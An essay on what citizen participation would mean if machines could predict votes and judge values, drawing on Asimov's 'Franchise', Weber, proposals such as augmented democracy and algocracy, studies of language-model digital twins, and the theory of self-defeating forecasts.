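# Public participation in politics when machines can judge values and predict behaviour

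## The question and its two assumptions

Public participation is what citizens do to influence or share in collective decisions, such as voting, deliberating, serving on juries and councils, petitioning and protesting. The usual arguments for it rest on two assumptions. The first is that a government cannot know what its citizens want without asking them. The second is that no expert has a better claim than citizens do to say what their society should aim at. Advances in artificial intelligence (AI) make both assumptions less secure. Suppose software could forecast how each person would vote and competently judge whether a policy is fair or worth its cost. A government could then learn what citizens want and evaluate its policies without consulting anyone, and it is unclear what citizens could still contribute, or whether their participation would matter.

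### Asimov's voter

The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov explored one half of this situation, the prediction of behaviour, in "Franchise", a short story published in the magazine *If* in August 1955. The UNIVAC I computer had correctly predicted the winner of the 1952 American presidential election, and Asimov imagined how the technique might have developed by 2008. In the story, people grew impatient waiting for the count, so engineers built machines that projected the total by comparing the earliest votes with past votes from the same places. Later they built Multivac, a computer half a mile long that "can tell from just one voter" what the result will be. The law professor Daniel Solove quotes the line on the website of his training company, TeachPrivacy.

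The voter for 2008 is Norman Muller, a clerk from Bloomington, Indiana, whom Multivac has picked as the most representative American of the year. It already has nearly all the data it needs, except for what an official calls "certain imponderable attitudes of mind". Muller does not want the job. In The Forward's retelling, *How sci-fi visionary Isaac Asimov foresaw the madness of our forthcoming election*, he has no strong feelings about either candidate, or about much else. He answers questions for three hours and afterwards remembers only one, about the price of eggs, which he did not know. A fan-written guide, TV Tropes' *Franchise*, adds that instruments track his blood pressure, heartbeat, sweat and brain waves while he answers, and that nobody asks him about a candidate or a platform. He ends the day proud of having voted. The story closes by stating that the citizens of this "electronic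 democracy" have exercised their "free, untrammeled franchise" through him.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2017), in *Lessons From Isaac Asimov's Multivac*, took the story as the technocrat's dream, or dystopia, of using technology to smooth out democracy's imperfections. The machine in the story only forecasts. Marginal Revolution's *My Politico piece on Isaac Asimov and the ideologies of the future* (2013) describes it as estimating which candidate is going to win, which doesn't show that the winner deserves to. If the Americans of 2008 were about to choose badly, a perfect Multivac would produce the same bad choice. One can also imagine a machine, absent from Muller's election, that cannot predict how anybody will vote but can judge which of two candidates would govern more justly.

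The question involves two separate assumptions. Complete prediction is the assumption that a machine can forecast every choice a person will make, including political choices. Machine judgment is the assumption that a machine can make value judgments, which concern what is good, right or more important rather than what is or will be the case. The two are easy to confuse because a machine might predict people's value judgments. Suppose a model correctly forecasts that 62% of a town's residents would oppose closing its hospital. The forecast bears on whether the hospital ought to close only once somebody adds a principle, such as that the majority should have its way about hospitals. That principle is a value judgment, which no amount of polling data can establish.

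Multivac also differs from the projections that broadcasters make on election night, because the later count can prove those projections wrong. In Asimov's 2008, each citizen in effect receives a predicted vote, which the system derives from a model's forecast and the citizen never casts. There is no count that could show the forecast to be mistaken. Solove reads the story as a satire on faith in such forecasts. He doubts that the forecasting would work at all, and cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who say that accurate prediction of social behaviour "is not a solvable technology problem".

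### Facts, ends and umbrellas

The distinction between forecasting and judging is much older than the computer, and a good deal of modern government depends on it. The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) gave its best-known statement in two Munich lectures published in 1919. In "Science as a Vocation" he argued that scholars can tell people which means will reach a given end, what else those means will bring about, and whether their aims are consistent with one another, but cannot, as scholars, tell them which ends to have. "Politics as a Vocation" makes a similar distinction between officials and politicians. An official who thinks an order is wrong should object but, if his superior insists, carry it out as conscientiously as if he agreed with it. A politician, by contrast, should take a stand and answer for it personally.

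Weber had a reason for putting the line there. He had learned his philosophy of science largely from the neo-Kantians, German philosophers who had revived Kant's theory of knowledge and for whom the place of value judgments in scholarship had become a pressing problem. One of them, his colleague Heinrich Rickert, assumed that every culture has some values which all its members accept as valid, and that an unbiased historian must agree on what these are. Weber kept much of Rickert's framework. But he no longer believed that reason could supply a universal law of conduct, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Weber* (2007) explains. If he was right about that, then no amount of learning qualifies anyone to rank ultimate ends on behalf of other people, and the choice falls to those who must live with the result or answer for it. (If he was wrong, and there is such a thing as expertise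 about ends, then machines might one day have it.)

Weber's own scheme left more of the choosing to politicians than to citizens. He campaigned in 1917 for universal suffrage and a stronger parliament, and after the war for a president with a direct popular mandate, but in his scheme voters mostly chose leaders. The version now familiar in democracies gives the public more say. For example, engineers estimate what a bypass will cost and how many minutes it will save, and citizens and their representatives decide whether it is worth cutting through a wood to build it.

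Ordinary automation doesn't change this arrangement, because it only takes over the experts' half. In the Berggruen Institute's *Digital Technology and Government*, the British author Jamie Susskind expects bureaucracy, which Weber praised as a "precision instrument", to give way in time to digital systems that do the same work better. Those systems would replace Weber's officials but not his politicians. Complete prediction would change the arrangement. Citizens would still be the source of the ends, but nobody would need to ask them. If machines could judge values, citizens would no longer even be the only possible source.

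*Prediction Machines* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018), by three economists at the University of Toronto, gave the old division its modern form. It treats AI as a technology of prediction and reserves judgment for people. In its example, the likelihood of rain doesn't help someone decide whether to carry an umbrella unless they know how much they like staying dry and dislike carrying it. Let *p* be the chance of rain, *w* how much a person minds getting wet, and *c* how much they mind carrying an umbrella. It makes sense to carry one when *p* × *w* is greater than *c*. Suppose the forecaster puts *p* at 0.3. Someone whose *w* is 10 and *c* is 2 should take the umbrella, since 3 is more than 2. Someone with the same *c* but a *w* of only 5 should leave it at home, since 1.5 is less than 2. Both decisions are correct even though the forecast is the same, because the two people mind getting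 wet to different degrees.

Agrawal and his co-authors concluded that better prediction makes judgment more valuable, and that machines do not provide judgment: "Only humans do". This is a comforting thought for politics, because better forecasts of each policy's effects would make more depend on citizens saying what they want.

The comfort could fail in two ways. First, complete prediction could extend to judgment. The quantities *w* and *c* are facts about a person, and a model that has observed the person on a hundred wet mornings can estimate them and pack the umbrella without being asked. This does not refute the economists, since the person's own preferences still settle whether the estimate is right, but the person no longer needs to state them. Second, and more radically, a machine might judge how much a person *ought* to mind getting wet, or how much a town ought to mind losing its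 wood, and give reasons good enough that people defer to it. Agrawal and his co-authors ruled this out in 2018. Susskind, writing shortly after the American midterm elections of that year, was more guarded. He pointed out that algorithms were already helping to decide who got credit, insurance and jobs, and how long offenders spent in prison. These decisions all have moral content, he noted, although a human designer or owner set each system's direction. In his view, machines with moral autonomy did not yet exist, but that was "the direction of travel".

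### Three proposals

People have proposed several ways of building such machines into government. In a 2021 IE University survey, 51% of European respondents supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, as did more than 75% in China, 40% in the United States and 31% in Britain. The philosopher Theodore Lechterman reports these figures in *The Perfect Politician* and sorts the proposals by their view of what democracy is for. Sorting them by which of the two assumptions they depend on is just as useful.

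Augmented democracy is the physicist César Hidalgo's proposal to give every citizen a personal software agent. Citizens train their agents by answering surveys and sharing data, and the agents then negotiate with one another to draft and approve laws, reducing or eliminating the role of human politicians. The proposal requires nearly complete prediction, because each agent must predict what its owner would say about bills the owner has never read and which aims the owner would give up in a bargain. It does not require machine judgment. Susskind describes a similar idea from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which AI systems vote hundreds or thousands of times a day for citizens who have told the systems their values. In that system the citizens still do the judging, but only once and in advance.

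Data democracy is Susskind's term, from his book *Future Politics* (2018). Government infers what people want from the data they leave behind in daily life, such as journeys, purchases, searches and even metabolic rates, so nobody needs to train anything. It then uses the result to supplement or replace votes. Multivac is a data democracy with one interview added. This proposal also depends on prediction, but the prediction is harder to get right because what people do is weak evidence of what they want. Lechterman gives the examples of binge-watching and impulse-buying, which may show a person's vices better than their values. He also asks whether such a system should give preferences based on ignorance or hatred the same weight as others. Any answer is a value judgment, so a data democracy must either leave the question to its human designers or assume that machines can judge values. The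 same is true of choosing an aggregation rule, the procedure that turns many individual preferences into one collective decision.

Algocracy means rule by algorithms. In the strong form that Lechterman imagines, a machine he calls the algocrat processes everything humanity has digitised and governs by its own view of justice and the common good. It may have information about citizens' preferences, but it is not bound by them and decides which of them deserve weight. Algocracy therefore depends on the quality of the machine's judgment about values. Quite modest forecasts of individual voters could be enough, since the algocrat does not have to follow their wishes, but it would still have to predict the effects of its policies.

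### What would count as taking part

Muller is proud because he believes that he has taken part in an election. The officials tell him so, and Multivac could not have finished its calculation without his answers. Saying what his participation lacks requires a standard, and theorists do not agree on one. This report stipulates that participation is meaningful if the act can change the result (effect), if the citizen formed the judgment that the act expresses (authorship), and if people can challenge the result and undo it (contestability). These tests are matters of degree, and ordinary elections meet them only in part, since one vote among millions hardly ever changes the result and many voters copy their opinions from a party or a parent.

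Muller has a little less influence on the result than he appears to. Different answers from him might have produced a different president, which seems to give him more influence than any voter in history. But Multivac picked him because his mind stands in for everyone else's, so his answers are useful only so far as they are typical, and another equally typical clerk should have led it to the same winner. The other citizens have no influence on election day, unless one counts the data they produced in the years before.

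He plainly did not author the decision. He formed no judgment about who should be president, and nobody asked him for one. He did not choose which of his reactions would count, and some of the evidence came from his sweat. Yet he fears that people will blame him for the decision if the result is bad.

Contestability fails too, because officials swear Muller to secrecy about the questions and his answers. They argue that the less anyone knows about Multivac, the less chance outsiders have of pressuring the men who service it. Secrecy may well protect the machine from tampering, but it also leaves a citizen who suspects an error with nothing to examine and no way to demand a recount. Solove sees a real counterpart in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin case. A court had sentenced Loomis with the help of COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. He asked to see how it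 had reached his score, but its maker claimed a trade secret, and the state's supreme court ruled against him.

Anyone who accepts both complete prediction and machine judgment has two outcomes to fear. In one, participation shrinks to a minimal illusion that humans matter. Elections and consultations continue, and citizens feel much as Muller felt, but the decisions come from elsewhere. In the other, humans go on ruling, but for a poor reason. Politicians can no longer compete on knowledge or wisdom, because machines provide better forecasts and judgments. They can still compete on being liked, so office might go to whoever has most of what Weber called charisma. These may not be the only possibilities. A state might openly abolish elections and let an algocrat govern. Citizens might also reserve some decisions for themselves by law, even where a machine would decide better, and accept the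 worse results. Both fears also depend on the two assumptions holding in full. Complete prediction is the easier one to check, because researchers can compare a forecast of a person's choice with the choice the person then makes.

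## How well machines predict individual political choices

Researchers test predictions of individual choices mainly with digital twins, which are models built from one person's data to answer as that person would. Most recent twins run on a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from huge amounts of text how to continue a given passage. Morris (2025), in *AI can't replace polling*, describes start-ups that sell "AI polls", which use language models in place of human respondents, and compares them to Asimov's fictional computer Multivac. Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organisation, rules out using AI to create or model public opinion and bases its results on real people's answers.

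### Building and testing a twin

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of how to build a twin. Its latest version uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers recruited 1,052 American adults in the summer of 2024. An AI interviewer talked with each of them for about two hours, starting with their life story and moving on to subjects such as race and experiences of arrest. The participants then filled in a personality questionnaire and the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running American survey of attitudes. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

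To make a twin, the researchers put material about a person into the model's prompt, the text it receives before it answers, and told it to imitate that person. Then they asked it survey questions. The material they tried included demographic details alone, the person's other survey answers, the interview transcript, and those survey answers and the transcript together. The prompt doesn't change the model itself, so the same model can imitate someone else when given a different prompt.

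The test measures prediction only if the material given to the twin does not already contain the answers. Park and colleagues removed each target question from the survey material and dropped 27 GSS questions that closely resembled something in the interview, which left 150. Even so, the interviews contained the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions, and a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For some questions, the twins' task was therefore closer to looking up an answer than to predicting one.

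Instead of prompting a model, researchers can fine-tune it, which means adjusting its parameters by training it further on examples. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on some participants' answers to the target questions and tested it on the other participants. This was more accurate than prompting, but it requires a sample of people who have already answered the same question, and no such sample exists for a bill that a parliament has just drafted.

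### What normalised accuracy hides

People do not always give the same answer when asked a question again, and it seems unfair to mark a model down for missing an answer that the person would have changed two weeks later. Researchers therefore often report normalised accuracy, which is the share of a person's answers that the model matches divided by the share that the person repeats when asked again. In an invented example, if a model matches 66 of a woman's 100 answers and she repeats 80 of the 100 when asked again, the model's normalised accuracy is 0.66 / 0.80 = 0.825.

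The twin was right 66% of the time, not 82.5%. She changed only 20 of her 100 answers, so at least 14 of the twin's 34 errors were on questions where she gave the same answer both times. The ratio also doesn't account for how easy the questions were, which makes a large difference in practice. The table shows the accuracies that Park and colleagues report for the GSS, each divided by the participants' own consistency of 79.5%.

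| Method | Answers matched | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 0.44 |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| Twin from demographics | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| Twin from interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Twin from interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| Fine-tuned model, interview and survey answers | 75.2% | 0.95 |

Giving everyone the most common answer scores 0.75 without using any information about individuals. A twin built from demographics is hardly better. The twin built from interview and survey answers is clearly better, but its score of 0.92 still means about 41 wrong answers out of 150 for the average participant.

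Newer models seem to have improved accuracy only slightly. The 2024 version of the study reported a normalised accuracy of 85% for twins built from interviews, and interview twins reach 87% with Claude Opus 5.5. This comparison is rough because the two versions may differ in other ways, but most of the rise to 92% seems to come from adding the survey answers. Three of the researchers, including Park, have a commercial interest in the method because they co-founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, although they designed the study and collected the data before the company existed.

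Predictions were worse for the economic games, in which players decide, for example, how much of a sum of money to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants' choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28, and the prompted twins were off by between 0.27 and 0.29. Two hours of interview did not improve the predictions. The twins chose too much like a rational player maximising earnings, while people are often more generous. In politics too, what people say about fairness may be a poor guide to what they will do when they have to give something up.

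### Questions nobody had asked before

A harder test is to ask twins about topics that their source material hardly covers. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) did this in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They started from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a public dataset of more than 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. The researchers invited these people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on topics such as hiring by algorithm and sharing misinformation, and asked their twins the same questions. In all, 1,784 people took part.

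Peng and colleagues measured accuracy by the distance between a person's answer and the twin's. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is one step out of a possible six, and its accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers and 0.734 for the same model with no information about the person. A model that received only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, statistically indistinguishable from the full twin, so the several hundred other answers added almost nothing to accuracy by this measure.

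The full twins did rank people somewhat better. Suppose two people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. A demographic model might give both a 3, while their full twins give 3 and 5. Both are wrong by one point each time, but the full twins get the order right. Correlation captures this difference. It is 1 when two sets of answers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Across the 164 outcomes, the average correlation between people and their full twins was 0.20, against 0.15 for the demographic model. It was lower still for political questions.

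The type of question probably matters more than the age of the model. Peng and colleagues got their main results from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but they also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and the highest correlation from any set-up was 0.23. The GSS asks about settled attitudes to religion, family and government, and a person's answers to some of its questions predict the rest well. Someone's opinion on a hiring algorithm they have just learned about is much harder to infer from a personality test.

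The two studies also had different results on whether twins capture individuals at all. In the mega-study, the full twins' answers were closer to the generic model's than to those of the people they imitated. Park and colleagues repeated the comparison on the GSS with Claude Opus 5.5 and found the opposite for their best twins, which matched the person 73% of the time and the generic model 64% of the time. So twins can capture individuals when the material is rich and the questions are familiar. But citizens also vote on unfamiliar questions, and the mega-study is the better guide to those.

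### Sixty-seven policies in Brazil

The closest test of Hidalgo's augmented democracy took place during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. A website called Brazucracia listed 67 policies from the programmes of the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva on the left and Jair Bolsonaro on the right. It showed visitors two policies at a time and asked which they preferred. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) analyses 8,719 of these choices by 267 participants, in a chapter based on a 2024 article by Gudiño-Rosero, Umberto Grandi and Hidalgo. Participants judged an average of about 33 of the 2,211 possible pairs each, so augmented democracy would use software to predict the rest.

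Gudiño-Rosero fine-tuned six language models on a random half of the participants and tested them on the other half. Each training example listed a participant's age, sex, education, location and political leaning, along with two policies and which one the participant had chosen. In the main test, he gave the models none of the choices made by the people they were predicting, so the predictions were more about a type of person, such as a young left-wing man with a master's degree in Rio, than about an individual. The best model, LLaMA-2, predicted the participant's choice correctly 76.7% of the time and the next three about 70%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

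He compared the models with what he calls a bundle rule, which assigns each voter the whole programme of the candidate on their side. Ordinary elections work in roughly the same way, since nobody can vote for both Lula's health policy and Bolsonaro's tax policy. The models did better than the rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. For instance, when left-wing participants preferred a policy of Lula's to one outside his programme, the rule predicted this 71% of the time and every model at least 80%. The rule can't make a prediction when both policies come from the same programme, but the models were right 65% to 77% of the time in those cases, so their predictions reflect more than party loyalty.

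These figures are still poor for a personal agent with the power to vote, since even the best model would choose wrongly in nearly a quarter of cases. Without fine-tuning, the models also always chose whichever policy came first, and even after fine-tuning, some chose the same policy in both orders less than 70% of the time. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may well be more consistent. Gudiño-Rosero considers LLMs unready for a full system of augmented democracy.

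### Why totals can be right when people are wrong

The same experiment gave much better results for the group as a whole. Here Gudiño-Rosero used each policy's win rate, the share of its pairings that it won. If *w*<sub>ij</sub> is the number of times participants chose policy *i* over policy *j*, the win rate of policy *i* is

*W*<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> *w*<sub>ij</sub> / Σ<sub>j</sub> (*w*<sub>ij</sub> + *w*<sub>ji</sub>).

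Win rates estimated from a random 5% of the participants, about 13 people, accounted for only about 30% of the variation in the full group's win rates. Adding a model's predictions for a fifth of the remaining participants raised this to about 75%. When the sample was a quarter of the participants, the predictions added only 7 to 10 percentage points.

Predicted vote totals can be accurate even when many individual predictions are wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If 520 of 1,000 voters prefer candidate A and 480 prefer B, a model with 85% accuracy gets 150 voters wrong. If it records 75 A voters for B and 75 B voters for A, the predicted total is exactly right. If all 150 are A voters recorded for B, the model gives A only 370 votes and predicts the wrong winner. Even in the first case, 150 people are assigned a vote they would not have cast.

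The errors may not cancel out within smaller groups either. Suppose 90% of a group supports A, and the model is wrong about 15% of the people on each side. It will predict 0.85 × 90 + 0.15 × 10 = 78% support for A, which is 12 points too low, because the group has many more A supporters to misclassify. In an evenly divided group, errors at the same rate would cancel out.

Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the open model Llama 3.1 to predict how nearly 11,000 survey respondents had voted in the American elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020. Individual accuracy was close to 85%, but the predicted vote share of some demographic groups was wrong by 10 points or more. The 85% is less impressive than it looks because each voter's profile included their ideology, which in the United States strongly predicts the choice between a Democrat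 and a Republican. The researchers also left out people who abstained or voted for another party, so the models never had to predict who would turn out.

Asking the model several times and taking the majority answer did not help, because a mistake the model makes every time is also the majority answer. Telling the model to be fair could double the error for a group.

Predictions for whole populations can have a low error, but here too a low error can be easy to achieve. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) measures error as the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the simulated results to match the real ones. It reports an error of about 3% for Claude Opus 5.5 on new questions. On another set of questions, the paper's own model had an error of 4.5%, while simply using the national figure gave an error of 5.6%.

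Although a pollster may need only the totals, accurate totals do not show that twins can replace respondents. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) distinguishes how well twins reproduce an average difference from how well each twin tracks its own person. The second limits how much the twins can reduce the need for human data. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, add that agreement with people on one set of questions cannot rule out a systematic bias on the next. They cite a replication of 156 experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people.

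### Stereotypes and uneven errors

Errors like these would harm some citizens more than others. In Brazil, all six models predicted left-wing participants better than centrists and conservatives, and college graduates better than everyone else, even after Gudiño-Rosero balanced the training data. In the mega-study, twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. A government that relied on the twins would more often misread poorer people and people with strong views, whom it may already have trouble hearing.

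Richer data can narrow the gaps in accuracy between groups. With demographics alone, Park and colleagues found a difference of 7.9 percentage points between the ideological groups that their twins predicted best and worst. With interview and survey material, the difference fell to 5.2 points, the same as the difference in how consistently the groups repeated their own answers. The remaining difference is hard to attribute to model bias, because some groups gave less stable answers.

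Models can also stereotype people by exaggerating how typical they are of their group. The average correlation between a person's attitudes and their ideology was 0.26 among Park's participants but 0.57 among the demographic twins, so the simulated Americans were far more predictable from their ideology than the real ones. For the richer twins, the correlation was 0.38, which is still too high. Pew Research Center reports a similar pattern across studies of AI-generated opinion, which tends to stereotype groups, represents Republican views less well than Democratic ones, and understates how much people disagree. A model that stereotypes is likely to mispredict the votes of people with atypical views, such as a conservative who wants higher taxes or a socialist who opposes immigration.

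Removing demographic facts from the prompt can reduce or increase errors, depending on which fact is removed. When Qi and colleagues left out gender, the largest error for a gender group fell by 42% with Claude and 22% with Llama. Leaving out education cut Claude's largest education-group error by 64%. But leaving out race raised the average error across groups by more than 40%. Presumably the models had been giving too much weight to gender and education, while race added information about voting that the rest of the profile lacked.

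### From answers to lives

All these tests concern answers to questions, and most took place within weeks or months of when the twins' data was collected. Predicting what will happen to people over several years is harder. The best-known attempt is the Fragile Families Challenge, which the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues described in 2020 in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. They gave 160 research teams data on several thousand American families, from a child's birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen that the organisers had withheld, including school grades, eviction and material hardship.

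The best models accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in grades and hardship, and about a twentieth in the other outcomes. They were barely better than a simple statistical model with four variables. The challenge predates today's language models. In *The Book of Life approach* (2025), Verhagen, Salganik and colleagues, some of whom worked on the challenge, propose turning a person's life records into text that a language model can read. This lets models use much richer records, but it is not yet known how much of a life those records can predict.

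Life outcomes change what people want from politics. Someone who loses a job or a home between two elections may vote differently in the second. A forecast of that vote made at the first election would have to predict both the loss and the person's reaction to it.

### Noise in people or weakness in models

Machines are still far from predicting individual political choices completely. Even a very good digital twin, a model of a particular person, gets more than a quarter of familiar survey questions wrong. On unfamiliar questions, it is barely more accurate than a demographic profile. Better models or data could remove the errors caused by flaws in the current ones, but if people's answers are partly random, some errors will remain however good the models become.

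Some of it is certainly noise. Park's participants changed about a fifth of their GSS answers within two weeks, and few of them can have reconsidered their politics that thoroughly in that time. But a model could in principle predict more than 79.5% of their answers, the rate at which participants agreed with themselves. Suppose a man answers yes to a question 80% of the time, at random. Two of his answers will agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, but a model that always predicts yes will be right 80% of the time, so its normalised accuracy will be 1.18. If every GSS question were a yes-or-no question and all answers varied at random to the same degree, participants who agreed with themselves 79.5% of the time would be predictable about 88% of the time. The real limit is unknown, partly because people may have repeated some answers from memory, which would make them look more consistent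 than they are. But the best prompted twin, at 72.8%, probably has a fair amount of room to improve.

In the economic games, noise explains much less. Participants were highly consistent, with a correlation of 0.90 between their choices two weeks apart, but the correlation between their choices and their twins' choices was between 0.45 and 0.57. The twins did not capture something stable about people, either because the interviews did not contain it or because the model could not use it.

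The mega-study helps distinguish these two explanations. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical model on the same 500 answers. Unlike the twins, it could learn from up to 650 other people's responses to the question it had to predict, but the correlation between its predictions and people's answers was still below 0.29. So a better language model might not be much more accurate with the same questionnaire. The questionnaire seems to hold little information about how a person will respond to something new, even though psychologists and economists spent decades developing its scales.

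More intrusive data might improve the predictions. Park and colleagues suggest adding records of what people do, such as their everyday computer use, collected with their consent. A government with such records could probably predict its citizens better than any of these twins, though nobody has shown that it could predict them completely. None of these researchers showed participants a forecast before they answered, so none tested whether a prediction would stay correct once the person had heard it.

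## Whether a known prediction can stay correct

People may change their behaviour when they hear a forecast of it. Tulchinsky and Mason (2023), in an extract from their book *The Age of Prediction*, imagine election polls improving until the risk of a wrong forecast is close to zero. They ask why anybody who believed such polls would bother to vote, except in a very close race. But if enough of the predicted winner's supporters stay at home for this reason, the other candidate may win and the forecast will be wrong.

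Forecasters can try to allow for voters' reaction by publishing a lower figure for the favourite. But voters will react to that figure too, so it needs another correction, and it isn't obvious that the corrections ever end. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces this worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them false.

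### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

Two papers published in 1954 showed that the problem often has a solution. One, by the American social scientist Herbert Simon, was about election polls, while *The Predictability of Social Events*, by the economists Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), dealt mainly with market prices. Suppose pollsters forecast that a candidate will get a share *p* of the vote, and the candidate gets a share *F*(*p*) once voters have reacted. The forecast is correct if *F*(*p*) = *p*, in which case *p* is called a fixed point of *F*. At least one fixed point exists if *F* is continuous, meaning that a slight change in the forecast never makes the result jump.

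Both papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a general result from topology, but for a single vote share the intermediate value theorem is enough. Let *g*(*p*) = *F*(*p*) − *p* be the gap between the result and the forecast. If pollsters publish 0%, the candidate cannot get less than that, so *g*(0) ≥ 0. If they publish 100%, the candidate cannot get more, so *g*(1) ≤ 0. A continuous function cannot change sign without passing through zero, so *g*(*p*) = 0 for some *p* between 0 and 1. At that point *F*(*p*) = *p*, and the published forecast comes true.

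Suppose that *F*(*p*) = 0.60 − 0.3(*p* − 0.5). The candidate gets 60% if the polls predict a tie, and loses three points for every ten by which the forecast exceeds 50%. If pollsters publish 60%, the result will be 57%. Publishing 57% would give 57.9%, and publishing 57.9% would give about 57.6%. The corrections get smaller and the results approach the solution of *F*(*p*) = *p*, which is 0.75/1.3, or about 57.7%. If the pollsters publish that figure, the candidate will get the same share.

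Successive corrections don't always settle like this. If voters reacted five times as strongly to any forecast between 30% and 70%, a forecast of 60% would produce a result of 45%, publishing 45% would produce 67.5%, and publishing 67.5% would produce about 34%. Yet a forecast of 54% would still come true. Pollsters could calculate this figure directly if they knew *F*, but republishing each result as the next forecast would take them further and further from it.

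Knowing *F* is the hard part. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know how far the public will believe the forecast, because a half-believed forecast has different effects from a fully believed one. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in theory a statistically correct public prediction may not exist in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless forecasters use only a very narrow class of data. A machine that is supposed to replace votes would therefore have to predict both what each citizen wants and how citizens would react to hearing the prediction.

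### Where no forecast comes true

The proof fails if the response to a forecast can jump. For example, if a machine announces whether a voter will vote yes or no, and the voter always does the opposite, then either forecast will be wrong.

Announcing a probability doesn't necessarily help. If the voter votes no whenever the announced chance of a yes is above 50%, and yes otherwise, every announced probability will be wrong by at least 50 percentage points. He might react more smoothly, so that, for example, announcing a 70% chance of a yes leads to a real chance of 30%, and announcing 60% leads to 40%. A forecast of 50% would then be correct, but no more useful than tossing a coin.

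Whole electorates can behave in a similar way. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, the philosopher Scriven (1965) thought it highly plausible that the vote would jump when the forecast crosses 50%, where the predicted winner changes. Suppose a candidate would get 53% of the vote if she were forecast to lose or tie, but 5% of the electorate want only to give her a respectable defeat and would desert her if she were forecast to win. Any forecast of 50% or less would produce 53%, and any higher forecast would produce 48%, so no forecast would be right. If only 2% would desert her, a forecast of 51% would be correct.

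In 1982 the Norwegian mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected that Simon had no right to treat votes as a continuous variable, because they come in whole numbers. He also thought the proof redundant, since experience had already shown that published election forecasts can come true. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) argued that Simon's proof depends mainly on assumptions about society rather than on mathematics. Simon published a reply in the journal *Inquiry* that year and returned to the subject in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997). In a 1998 letter to *The Times Higher Education Supplement*, John Barrow of the University of Sussex again insisted that Brouwer's theorem cannot apply to discrete choices.

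An approximate version of Simon's result holds without continuity. Suppose there are *N* voters and changing the forecast by one vote never changes the result by more than *L* votes. The result minus the forecast is zero or more when the forecast is 0 votes, and zero or less when it is *N*. Unless some forecast is exactly right, this gap must change sign between two neighbouring forecasts. It can fall by at most *L* + 1 votes between them, because the result moves by up to *L* and the forecast by one. At least one of the two forecasts is therefore wrong by no more than (*L* + 1)/2 votes. If *L* is 1, the error is at most one vote, which hardly matters in an electorate of a million but is the whole result when the only voter does the opposite of what is forecast. So Aubert was right about the theorem, but Scriven's objection is more serious for elections, because *L* is very large if 5% of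 the voters suddenly desert a candidate.

Perdomo offers a way round jumps. In his example, the chance of an event is always one percentage point higher than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point lower if it is above 50%. No single forecast can be right. But a forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between 50% and a figure very slightly above it will be right on average, because the two errors cancel out, though this falls well short of complete prediction. Perdomo also proves that forecasters can learn rules of this kind by trial and error, however people react. The error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of trials, so reducing it to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many. A hospital with thousands of patients a year could collect that many trials more easily than a country with a general election every four or five years.

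### Secret forecasts

Keeping a forecast secret can protect it, but Scriven argued that secrecy is not always enough. A sealed prediction of the contrary man's vote could be accurate, because he would have nothing to contradict. But imagine a voter who wants above all to prove the machine wrong, has all the information it uses, and can work out what follows from that information before he votes. If it follows that he will vote yes, he can draw the same conclusion and vote no, which makes the conclusion false. True information therefore cannot imply either vote, so the machine has no good grounds for any prediction, even a sealed one.

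To defeat a prediction he knows about, a voter must care more about being unpredictable than about whatever he loses by picking the option he likes less. Few people would turn down a good job to spite a forecast, but a voter risks less by doing so, since a single vote hardly ever changes the result. Even so, most voters presumably have no such motive, and Scriven accepted that people without it can remain predictable even when they know the prediction. And if a voter has only two options and two predictors disagree, one of them must be right. A second machine, unknown to him, could use the first machine's forecast and his habit of contradicting it to predict his vote correctly.

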